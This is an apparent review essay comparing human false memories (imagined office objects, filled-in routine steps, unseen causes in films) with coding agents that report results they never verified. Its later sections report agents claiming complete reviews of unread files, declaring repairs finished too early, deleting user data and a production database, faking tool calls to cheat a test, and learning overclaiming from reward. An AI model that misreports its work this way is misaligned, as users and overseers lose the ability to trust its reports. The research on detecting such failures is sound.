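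This suggests that the answer depends on the kind of inference. Singer and Remillard distinguish bridging inferences, which connect parts of a text, from elaborative ones, which only extend it. If Valerie leaves early for a birthday party and then spends an hour at the mall, the reader needs the idea of a present to connect the two events. In many earlier experiments, people responded to bridging inferences about as quickly as to stated ideas, and more slowly to elaborative ones. The inference that the block broke is elaborative, because no later sentence depends on it. There are exceptions when the context leaves little choice. Readers may well store "turkey" when a text mentions a bird for Thanksgiving.

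However, quick responses do not prove that readers stored an idea in lasting memory, because an idea can be active only briefly. When Singer and Remillard tested stories like Valerie's, the estimate for recollection was .39 if the story mentioned the present and .20 if it only implied it. Showing a word from the story first raised the estimate for stated words to .55 but left the estimate for implied words almost unchanged, at .21. Even the inferences that readers have most reason to make seem to leave weaker memories than statements do.

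Duff, Anand and Rysling (2023), in *No cost for canceling causal inferences*, looked for signs that readers commit to inferences during reading. For example, "Sally voted for the candidate that has a progressive platform" suggests that she did so because of the platform. The researchers reasoned that if readers commit firmly to this explanation, giving it up should take extra effort. They found no sign of this extra effort in short English narratives. The readers may have held the inference only loosely, or may not have made it yet.

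An inference made early also doesn't necessarily replace the original in memory. Kowalski's dissertation, *Understanding and remembering pragmatic inferences* (2018), examined the word "some", which often suggests "not all". At first, people had access only to the literal meaning, and the narrower interpretation they reached later did not override it in memory. Something similar could happen with the karate champion, although inferring "broke" adds an event rather than narrowing the sentence's meaning.

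Rebuilding at the test seems the better explanation for sentences like Brewer's, at least where the outcome connects to nothing else. The main evidence against it is Till's finding that implications make better cues for people who listened for understanding, but this may reflect a vague inference of the kind McKoon and Ratcliff describe. Spiro and Esposito's method could test the explanation more directly. Participants would hear that the champion hit the block, but not what happened to it, and learn about the quarrel afterwards. If they had already stored "broke", many should still recall it, but if they work out the outcome when asked, the quarrel should make that answer much less common. Some participants would need to answer immediately, in case the quarrel had led them to correct an inference they had already made.

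## False memory for rooms, routines and unseen causes

A listener who remembers "broke" may be remembering what the speaker seemed to mean. Someone who looks around a room has no speaker to interpret, so if they later remember objects that were not there, they have probably drawn on their knowledge of such rooms. In experiments with rooms, written routines and films, people may infer the contents of a place, a step in the middle of a routine, or the cause of an event they saw. An agent that assumes its tests passed infers a result from an action, and not all of these errors are of that kind.

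### Objects that were not in the office

In an experiment that William Brewer and James Treyens published in 1981, an experimenter led each participant to what looked like a graduate student's office and asked them to wait. After 35 seconds, the experimenter took them to another room and asked what they remembered of the office. Until then, participants had no reason to think the office was part of the experiment.

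The office contained a desk, a chair and other ordinary furniture, along with a few unexpected objects, such as a skull. It contained no books. Thirty participants wrote down everything they could remember. All but one mentioned the desk, eight mentioned the skull, and nine reported books.

Retellings can make the error sound more common than it was. Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office*, a textbook feature, lists a telephone, a lamp and a coffee cup among the objects that many participants falsely remembered. In the written recall test, only one or two people in 30 reported each of these, though more falsely reported books.

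Brewer and Treyens also had other people rate how likely objects were to be in such an office and how noticeable they were. Participants were more likely to recall objects with high ratings on either scale. The effect of likelihood is hard to interpret for objects that were in the room. Someone who writes "desk" may remember the desk or may just assume that an office has one, and the answer is correct either way. Reports of absent objects give some idea of how often people make such assumptions. If nine people in 30 reported books that weren't there, a few of the 29 who reported the desk may have been assuming it too, but probably not most.

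Other participants drew the room or took a recognition test. Those who took the test rated how sure they were of having seen each of 131 objects, 61 of which had been in the office. Among the objects that had not been there, they gave higher ratings to those typical of an office.

Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, later used a similar office to study the experience of remembering. Some participants knew in advance that they should learn the room's contents, and others did not. In research of this kind, people tend to recollect unusual objects best, but they more often falsely recollect typical ones.

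In this error, people infer the contents of a place from the kind of place it is, rather than inferring an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. An agent would make the equivalent error if its summary mentioned a configuration file only because projects of that type normally have one.

### Unstated steps of a routine

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, studied what people know about routines, which psychologists call scripts. They first asked students to list about 20 things people do on a familiar occasion. The 33 students who described a restaurant visit listed 730 actions between them, and only four of these appeared on just one list. The most common were sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Someone who knows this routine and reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left can easily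 answer whether he ate.

The memory experiments used nine other types of routine, such as visiting a doctor or dentist, going to a party and making a hot drink, so they did not measure an error rate for restaurants. Each routine had about 20 steps, and each story stated about eight of them. One story describes Bill arriving at the dentist's office and looking at the posters on the wall, but does not mention him checking in with the receptionist.

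In the recall experiment, 18 students read 18 stories in ten minutes. They spent 20 minutes on another task and then had one minute to write down each story. They were asked to use the exact words if possible and to give the gist otherwise. When students had read only one story about a routine, 19% of the actions they wrote down were unstated steps. The share was 31% when they had read two stories about the same type of routine, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist, and 28% when they had read three.

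About half an hour after reading, 45 students in the recognition experiment rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read the sentence) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Stories read about the routine | Stated steps | Unstated steps | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so after one story people were on average undecided about whether they had read the unstated steps. After two or three stories, they leaned towards thinking they had.

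Part of this increase comes from mixing up the stories. Someone who read that John checked in at the doctor's may later remember reading that Bill checked in at the dentist's. But the ratings also rose for steps that none of the stories stated, from 3.49 after one story to 4.75 after two or three. Bower and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the data, and they warn that they had not balanced the materials for this comparison.

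If the effect of similar stories carries over to agents, it may matter more than the basic error rate, because an agent's history often contains many near-identical episodes. A compactor might read about nine test runs that passed and a tenth that returned no result, and write that all ten passed.

Bower and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. In one, readers fill in the whole routine up to the last step that the story mentions, and mark each step in memory as either stated or derived. Once the markers fade, readers can't tell which steps were stated. But this doesn't easily explain why reading about a doctor affects memory for a story about a dentist, because the reader would have a separate copy of the routine for each story.

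They therefore preferred the other explanation, in which readers store only the sentences they read, but reading also activates the steps of the general routine, especially the stated ones. On the test, people first look for the sentence itself in memory. If they don't find it, they judge by how active the corresponding step is. A second story about the same routine can make that step more active.

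The stories began with the reason for the visit or outing and ended with the person leaving or finishing, so most of the missing steps fell between events the reader knew about. The inference that Bill checked in can draw on both his arrival and his later treatment, unlike a guess about how an action turned out that is based on the action alone.

### How much error schema theory should predict

Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher reviewed this research in 1983 and argued that memory is often more accurate and detailed than schema theories predict. Those theories hold that people keep mainly what fits the schema, reduce it to its gist and reconstruct the rest. If so, people should quickly forget exact wording and incidental details, and distortions should be common. Alba and Hasher cited experiments in which people remembered such details, and they considered substantial distortion much less common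 than the theories implied.

The experiments with offices and routines give them some support. Twenty-one of the 30 people who described the office reported no books. Students who had read one story about a routine recalled an average of 3.03 stated steps and only 0.80 unstated ones, although more steps were unstated than stated. Bower and colleagues themselves remarked on this "considerable surface memory". They also found that people remembered events that interfered with a routine better than its ordinary steps. Bellezza and Bower (1981) mention several studies in which people did not recall information better when it fit a schema.

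One reply is that a theory can include schemas without denying any of this. Bower and colleagues preferred the explanation that people remember the sentences they read and fall back on the routine only when they have forgotten those sentences. If so, errors should be fairly rare soon after reading and more common later. Bellezza and Bower describe a study by Graesser and colleagues that fits this prediction. Straight after the stories, people recalled typical actions less well than atypical ones, but a week later they recalled the typical actions better. People are unlikely to gain memories of ordinary actions over a week, so they were probably inferring more of them. Correct answers can therefore make memory seem more accurate than it is, as with the desk in the office.

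Alba and Hasher seem to be right that these errors are usually a minority of what people report. But their criticism applies less to the narrower claim that errors concentrate on typical objects and steps, where people have least reason to suspect them. The errors are also hard to attribute to fading memory, because people watching films can make similar ones within seconds.

### Causes that people never saw

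In 2001, Sharon Hannigan and Mark Reinitz reported an experiment with slides of everyday activities. Some slides showed an effect without its cause, such as oranges on the floor of a supermarket. People later tended to recognize a picture of the likely cause, a shopper taking an orange from the bottom of the pile, although they had never seen it.

Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, found a similar error with films. In their first experiment, 58 people each watched six films of about 30 seconds in which someone kicked, threw or struck an object. Strickland and Keil cut the moment of contact or release, usually a little over a third of a second, from half of the films. One group then saw the object fly away. Another saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking, and a third saw the same footage as the first group with its segments in reverse order. After each film, participants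 looked at a series of still pictures and decided whether each one had appeared in it.

People who saw the object's flight were much more likely to say they had seen the missing moment. The groups did about equally well on the other pictures, so the flight did not make people say "yes" more often in general. The picture of the missing moment appeared an average of 11 seconds after the film. When it was the first picture shown, one second after the film, the error rate was 78%. A second experiment with five new films produced the same pattern.

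Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the statistical evidence for the differences was only moderate. In *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* (2020), Kominsky, Baker and colleagues tested the effect again with 206 people and a preregistered plan. They used animations of unfamiliar events with no human actors, such as a bar swinging towards a ball.

| Experiment | "Saw" the missing moment, flight shown | "Saw" the missing moment, flight not shown |
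|---|---|---|
| Strickland and Keil, first | 74% | 51% |
| Strickland and Keil, second | 55% | 28% |
| Kominsky and colleagues, first | 71% | 38% |
| Kominsky and colleagues, second | 65% | 38% |

For Strickland and Keil, the right-hand column gives the results for irrelevant footage. Footage in the wrong order produced almost the same rates as irrelevant footage, at 47% and 27%.

Kominsky and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant ending reduces errors simply by distracting people from what came before it. They showed another group the actual contact and then an irrelevant ending. These people recognized the contact 82% of the time, so the ending had not made them forget it. The result also shows that people don't need a script for the particular event, because nobody had seen these machines before.

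Their second experiment, with 272 people, separated the ball's flight from its consequences. Some animations showed the ball in flight but no collision. Others showed a cylinder falling over as if the ball had hit it, but didn't show the ball. Only the animations that showed the ball increased the errors. This complicates the idea that people reason from effect to cause, since a falling cylinder is also an effect of the launch. Viewers seem to need to see where the object went, not just evidence of what it did.

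A third experiment again used filmed actions, such as throwing a dart. People made fewer errors (68% against 78%) when the dart reappeared too far along its path. Replacing the dart in mid-flight with a ball of paper made no detectable difference, although most people noticed the change.

Viewers are used to films that skip parts of an action, and someone who says they saw a kick may only mean that a kick took place. *Filling the gap despite full attention* (Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff, 2019) tested this by telling 64 students exactly what might be missing. The students watched clips from a Swiss football match and pressed a key as soon as they saw a player touch or release the ball. In half of the clips, the researchers had cut the 160 milliseconds before the camera angle changed, which included the contact.

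The students still reported the missing contact more often if the next shot showed the ball in flight. The same thing happened when they waited until the end of the clip to answer, and they were not noticeably less confident when they made this error. Unlike the people whom Harris and colleagues warned, these students knew exactly which moment to watch for. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

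### Forward and backward inference

A viewer who sees a foot swing towards a ball could predict the contact and later mistake the prediction for something they saw. This would be an inference from action to result, like an agent's assumption that a command succeeded. The viewer could also infer the contact afterwards, from the ball's flight.

Papenmeier and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 40 students. In half of the clips, a white screen replaced the shot that followed the cut. If prediction were enough to create the error, students should have reported seeing the missing contact even when the white screen followed. But the white screen led to no more errors than irrelevant footage did. Errors increased only when the next shot showed the ball in flight, and the researchers concluded that viewers infer the contact from what they see afterward.

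This is good evidence against the idea that people mistake predictions for perceptions without any further support, but weaker evidence against prediction playing any role. Papenmeier and colleagues mention a theory in which people become aware of a prediction only once something they see confirms it. Under that theory, viewers could predict the contact from the player's movement, and the ball's flight could confirm it.

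People also made some errors when they saw no flight at all, and a few of these may be forward inferences from the player's or machine's movement. In the first experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, people who saw an irrelevant ending accepted 38% of the pictures of the missing moment and 31% of pictures that were plainly wrong, for example because an object had changed colour. The two kinds of picture are too different for an exact comparison, but the small gap suggests that forward inference caused few of the errors.

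Boger and Strickland (2025), in *Object persistence explains event completion*, question whether causes matter at all. In the first half of their basic two-second animation, a ball moves off across a soccer field, and the second half shows the goal. The ball could be missing from either half. Afterwards, people chose between two versions of a frame, one with the ball and one without.

Across seven experiments with 276 people, participants who saw the ball only in the second half wrongly added it to the first half 30% of the time. Those who saw it only in the first half added it to the second half 28% of the time. These similar rates conflict with the view that people fill in only the earlier part of an event.

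People in these experiments who saw a shot and remembered the ball near the goal don't seem to have been inferring the result of the shot. They made similar errors when the animation ran in reverse, and when the two halves took place in visibly different rooms. In one version, a large wall stood directly in front of the ball. The wall should have made anyone inferring the result less willing to place the ball near the goal, but it made no significant difference. The error looks like that of an agent that starts a test run and records a pass, but it may have a different cause.

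Boger and Strickland propose that seeing an object creates a lasting memory of it, which people then extend to parts of the event where it was absent. The errors almost disappeared when the wrong frame contained a different object, such as a monkey's head instead of the ball. This fits their explanation, but such a frame is also easier to reject because it shows something that was not in that animation.

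Persistence does not fully explain the results from the earlier films either. All of Strickland and Keil's viewers saw the object before the cut, but those who then saw it in flight made more errors about the contact. Boger and Strickland accept that other cues may make the effect stronger. They asked their own participants only whether an object was present, and remembering a ball in the wrong frame is different from remembering a kick.

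The film that ends in a white screen is the most similar to the case of an agent whose test output breaks off before the result. Viewers saw an action and then nothing, and they made few extra errors. A white screen makes it obvious that something is missing, but sentences like "The karate champion hit the cinder block", or "Ran the tests" in a summary, look complete without giving the result. The closest human match is therefore in the experiments with language, such as Brewer's and Harris's.

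Readers also tend to expect people to achieve what they set out to do. But Langston's university lecture notes, *Psychology of Language, Notes 8*, describe such forward inferences as usually elaborative, so an agent may not make them until it reads its summary.

The case resembles a different human study if the history continues. If the agent starts the tests and then publishes the fix, the missing test result lies between two known steps of a routine, like Bill's visit to the receptionist, and the compactor can infer it from either step. If the history instead shows customers logging in successfully, and the compactor concludes that the tests must have passed, it is reasoning backward from later evidence, as people did with the oranges on the supermarket floor.

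## Coding agents that report outcomes they did not check

A compactor that writes down an unconfirmed test result is filling a gap in work it has only read about. Agents make the same mistake about their own work, sometimes within minutes of doing it and with the whole history still in their input.

### The lost files in Gemini CLI

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on a Windows computer. Gupta was a product manager and, as Slashdot reports, not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Readers of a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, quote enough of the session to reconstruct what followed:

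1. The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it decided to create a new folder next to it and move the files there.
2. It ran the command `mkdir` to create the new folder and carried on as though the folder existed.
3. It ran `move *` to put everything into the new folder. On Windows this command moves files but not subfolders. The agent found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them separately.
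4. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop, and neither could the agent. It told him that the original folder was now empty and that it had lost his data.

Gemini CLI assumed that it had created the new folder, and listing the desktop's contents would have shown whether the folder existed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) attributes the loss to the lack of such a check. It repeats Gupta's explanation that `mkdir` failed and Windows then treated the missing folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last survived.

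The claim that the files were overwritten is itself an inference, and it may be wrong. Gupta admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written his analysis with the help of AI. Overwriting would have left a single file with the folder's name, but a reader who went through the output found no such file. Another reader pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name. Someone else claimed that Windows creates the missing folder, in which case the files should have been on the desktop where Gupta looked.

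The agent instead told Gupta that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent his files to an unknown location. "Silently" implies that it had seen no error message. It inferred the failure from a folder that nobody could find, much as people infer a shopper's mistake from oranges on the floor.

The agent qualified its explanation with "likely", but WinBuzzer states as fact that the folder was never created. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes the agent as misinterpreting a failed command, although it attributes the whole account to Gupta. The commands and the missing folder are well supported, but the failure of `mkdir` is a plausible guess that people stated more confidently as they retold the story.

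### Claims that agents withdrew when challenged

One incident can't show what sort of unchecked claims agents usually make. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for them in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They selected cases in which a developer challenged something the agent had reported about its work, and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the record of the session. For 56 of the 395 claims, the record did not settle what had happened. The other 339 fall into eleven types:

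| What was wrong with the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Work called complete when a required part was missing | 110 |
| Promised behaviour that fails under some condition | 71 |
| Intermediate result used as proof of a working function | 56 |
| Cause stated without enough evidence | 25 |
| Result of a check misreported | 21 |
| Incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |
| Action misreported | 13 |
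| Work or result credited to the wrong object | 13 |
| Work or result credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| Wrong quantity | 11 |
| Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

Some claims count under more than one type, so the numbers add up to slightly more than 339. The first three rows together make up 69% of the claims, and Yang and colleagues group them as overstated task success.

The 56 claims that rest on an intermediate result most resemble the login example, in which editing a function was taken as fixing a bug. In the two cases below, the agents' conclusions were pragmatic inferences. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another session, an agent added calls to a routine meant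 to create database tables, and wrote that this ensured the tables existed. The routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the tables were still missing.

In one of the 21 misreported checks, the agent's claim went only slightly beyond the result it saw. The agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The only line left was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Two other checks, of the translations and the build, had succeeded, and the agent reported "All clean."

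"No fixes applied" means only that Biome changed nothing, though it can be misread as meaning that nothing needed fixing. Biome can print that line together with a list of errors. A later run found a formatting error. The agent's own filter would have removed any line describing such an error, so the agent could not tell from the single line it received whether the code was clean. The result also looked complete because nothing marked the place of any missing lines, whereas the test output in the login example visibly broke off.

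In other cases, the agent observed something real but attributed it to the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an earlier version of the code. The new version had not started yet. This is close to a source-monitoring error in the strict sense, like wrongly remembering that Bill checked in at the dentist's because John checked in at the doctor's.

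An agent can also drop the uncertainty from a claim it received from elsewhere. In a session about silent audio, the agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report said that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had run a test to distinguish this component from the other possible causes.

### Actions that never took place

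Most of these agents did something and then overstated what it achieved. At least one of the 13 misreported actions was never taken. The agent was adding explanatory tooltips to a web page and said it had updated seven locations, including a button on a chart. For that button, it had created the shared tooltip component, imported it into the right file and written the explanatory text, but it had not added the tooltip to the button.

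The agent had made the preparations that normally lead to the missing edit and had made similar edits elsewhere on the page, so it may have filled in this one, as readers fill in missing steps of a familiar routine. This explanation fits the case well, but the record shows only the missing edit and the claim, not how the agent came to make that claim.

Agents also report reading files that they never opened, and researchers have measured this on a much larger scale.

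### How often reports contain unsupported claims

The 339 false claims cannot show how common the problem is, because every case in the sample had at least one. The sample also leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. A developer is more likely to notice that a feature still doesn't work than that an explanation of a bug was too confident, so overstated success may account for less than 69% of all false claims. Language models often give way when a user objects, so an agent's admission alone would be weak evidence, but Yang and colleagues checked the admissions against the records.

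To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, meaning false or unsupported ones, they drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of these (37%), and 100 of the 162 contained more than one.

They called a claim unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or the claim went identifiably beyond what the record established. The lack of a test run was not enough by itself. They did not count claims they could not settle against a report, so the 37% figure may be too low. But the share of individual claims that were unfaithful must be well below 37%, because a report can contain many claims. The 409 reports they later used to test a detector had almost six checkable claims each.

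The figure also covers errors other than assumed outcomes. The 162 include any report with a wrong count or a mistaken explanation, and the study does not break this sample down by type. All the sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their work with agents, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no log. Company projects could have higher or lower rates.

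The annotators judged each report by the records that existed before the agent wrote it, so the evidence against the unfaithful claims was generally available to the agent too. A model can use that evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the earlier records and instructions based on their eleven types. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given the same reports and records but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the claims it flagged wrongly were reasonable inferences, such as that installing packages had created the usual package-lock.json file.

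The time developers lost to these claims varied considerably. Where an agent admitted the error, resolving it took a median of three more user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent activity, but the means were 4.3 messages and almost 13 minutes.

### OverclaimBench

Real sessions differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why an agent made a claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents long but feasible tasks and checked whether they had looked at the files they were supposed to review. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from several hundred documents. The prompts also asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review.

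The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. This standard is generous, since an agent could see one line of a long file and get credit for the whole file. Another model then read the agent's final answer and a list of the files it had and hadn't seen, and judged what the agent claimed about coverage.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it did not mention the unread files (27.5%).

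| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file read | 366 | 32% |
| Files unread, and the agent said so | 152 | 77% |
| Files unread, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Files unread, but the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Only the last row clearly involves an agent reporting an action it did not perform. An agent that fails to mention a gap misleads its user but does not record an event that never happened. The best figure for the error this report covers is therefore 409 of 1,140 runs, or 36%.

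The right-hand column shows why the false claims matter. The researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each set of files. Agents that claimed a complete review missed them 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

Every model was misleading in at least 59% of its incomplete runs, but the models differed widely in how they misled. Grok 4.6 falsely reported a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned coverage, but falsely reported a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs.

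These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent that reviews three files will probably make far fewer unchecked claims.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for the results. For the eight proprietary models, the researchers checked that all the files in each task would fit in the context window together. The largest task would have filled 76% of the smallest window, and no other task would have filled more than 27%. A model may still make poor use of what is in its window, and an agent's own messages also take up space. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The agents that had read so little had short histories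 to keep track of, and their input contained a record of every file they had opened.

Using subagents helped agents complete their reviews more than it helped them report incomplete ones accurately. In a further experiment with six models, the researchers either forbade or required the use of subagents, which are helpers that take on part of a task and report back. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading was higher with subagents (94%) than without (81%), although outright false claims were less common (50% with subagents, 61% without). An agent that delegates has to rely on what its subagents tell it, and Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

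### Repairs declared too early

An agent can tell from its history whether it opened a file, but the history may not yet show whether a repair worked. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to an hour to repair a faulty application while it served simulated users. The 20 tasks used business software, an online shop and a copy of a workplace chat service. After the agent stopped, an automatic check monitored the service under continuing traffic for three minutes. It also tested whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger.

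Agents failed in 1,948 of 3,000 runs. In 756 of the failures, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still performing outside its normal range. In 782 failures, including some of the same runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not last. An agent that checked its change at that moment would have found nothing wrong, but would still have had to infer that the change would last.

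Some of these agents had made every necessary change. Of the 1,638 runs that contained the whole reference solution, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a backlog of jobs was still clearing, but more often the fault had left damage that the repair did not remove, such as duplicate records. In another 595 runs, the agent made only part of the necessary repair. Agents declared 549 of these runs complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

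Fu and colleagues grade the state of the service, not the agent's last message. Some agents may have added that they had not confirmed a full recovery, so the 756 failures are not a count of false statements. The failures show agents treating a correct action as a finished repair, or the absence of an alarm as a sign that the service was healthy.

Runs with more checks did not pass more often. Among runs with the whole solution in place, those with fewer than five read-only checks passed 63% of the time, and those with nine or more passed 52%. This may be partly because agents check more when something already looks wrong. Some agents also kept making changes and undid their own repair, for instance by raising a limit past its permitted maximum after setting it correctly. Extra reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at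 the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. A check is useful only if it tests the claim the agent is about to make, which here meant watching the service under traffic for long enough.

### Mistaken inference or rewarded overclaiming

These errors could arise because an agent infers a result and then treats it as one it has seen. They could also arise because reports of success earned the model better scores in training.

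Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. If the grader relies on the final report, an agent that skips half the files and claims to have read them all can score as well as one that read them. It may even score better than an agent that admits to skipping files. Smyth and colleagues point out that claiming to have done the work saves little effort on easy tasks but a lot on long, tedious ones.

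There is some direct evidence that training can have this effect. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned in training to add assurances of success to the predicted results. This raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate.

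Rewarded overclaiming also explains the silent omissions in OverclaimBench better than mistaken inference does. An agent that wrongly infers it read every file should say that it did when asked about the scope of the review. Saying nothing about coverage looks more like avoidance, although an agent writing a one-page brief may simply have left it out. Mistaken inference cannot explain a few incidents. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

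OverclaimBench's creators acknowledge that it does not test what caused the false claims. They mention that OpenAI responded to the problem in o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have done a complete review in 48% of the runs where they had not. The training therefore did not solve the problem, but it is unclear whether it helped, because there is no version of these models without it to compare.

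Other errors look much more like inference. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof, and in some runs the model approved it. In those runs, it restated the flawed step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. The model already had the whole file, so it had no tedious reading to avoid. It seems to have described the proof that such a file normally contains, as people do when they report seeing books in an office that had none. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and they don't say how often it happened.

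Some false reports also make the agent look worse. In another incident in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. A user in the Hacker News discussion of Gemini describes a milder case, in which an agent repeatedly failed to read the output of tests that had passed, assumed its code was wrong and rewrote it. A model trained only to appear successful would have little reason to invent failures. Such a model may still have learned that users like a full confession once something has gone wrong, which could explain Lemkin's case but not the rewritten code.

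The two explanations are hard to separate because most commands succeed. An agent that infers the usual outcome will report success, and so will an agent that has learned to please a grader. A better test would use a command that usually fails and cut off its output before the result. Agents that infer the usual outcome should then report failure, while agents that have learned to please a grader should still tend to report success.

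Both could also contribute to the same report. Smyth and colleagues consider the possibility that training tasks are easy enough for a model to do all the work it reports. Nothing would then teach it to distinguish finishing a task from saying that it has finished. Such a model would learn to associate certain kinds of work with a claim of success, and this association is similar to a schema.

Rewards might also affect how much evidence an agent needs before it reports an inference as a result. If graders never penalised an unchecked "tests pass", the agent had no reason to adopt a strict standard, like a person whose mistakes have no consequences. On this view, the agent infers the missing result from its general knowledge of software, and training determines how readily it reports that inference. This would explain the "All clean" report, where the agent went slightly beyond the real evidence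 it had. It is less convincing for an agent that read a tenth of the files and claimed to have read them all, because its own history contradicted the claim.

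## An entry-by-entry analysis of OpenClaw summaries

Language models also add unstated conclusions when they summarize other people's conversations, where they have no work of their own to exaggerate. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarize short everyday dialogues. In one, Greg calls Betsy "honey", says he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", although neither says so and he could be Greg's son from an earlier marriage.

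Ramprasad and colleagues called this a "circumstantial inference" (renamed "contextual inference" for publication), meaning a plausible conclusion based on cues in the conversation rather than direct evidence. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Parents don't tell each other whose son Johnny is, so someone summarizing their conversation for an outsider has to guess the relationship or leave it open.

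Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that distorted the dialogue or that the dialogue didn't support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one such passage. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of those by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. GPT-4 made fewer errors than BART overall, so a model can write more accurate summaries and still add more inferences of this kind.

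Ramprasad and colleagues think these inferences can be reasonable and even useful in casual conversation, but it would be more serious if a summary turned a patient's talk about blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes.

Later studies of medical notes found errors like this. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California used software that listened to their appointments and drafted the notes. They checked 356 drafts and found made-up content in 41 of them (11.5%). One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. Such advice is a normal part of many appointments, so the software may have filled it in from a schema. Clinicians in another trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*,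 noticed that the software tended towards particular diagnoses "and their typical features".

These rates depend heavily on the unit of counting. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counted sentences instead of notes. It found made-up content in only 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. But a note has many sentences, and 44% of the errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

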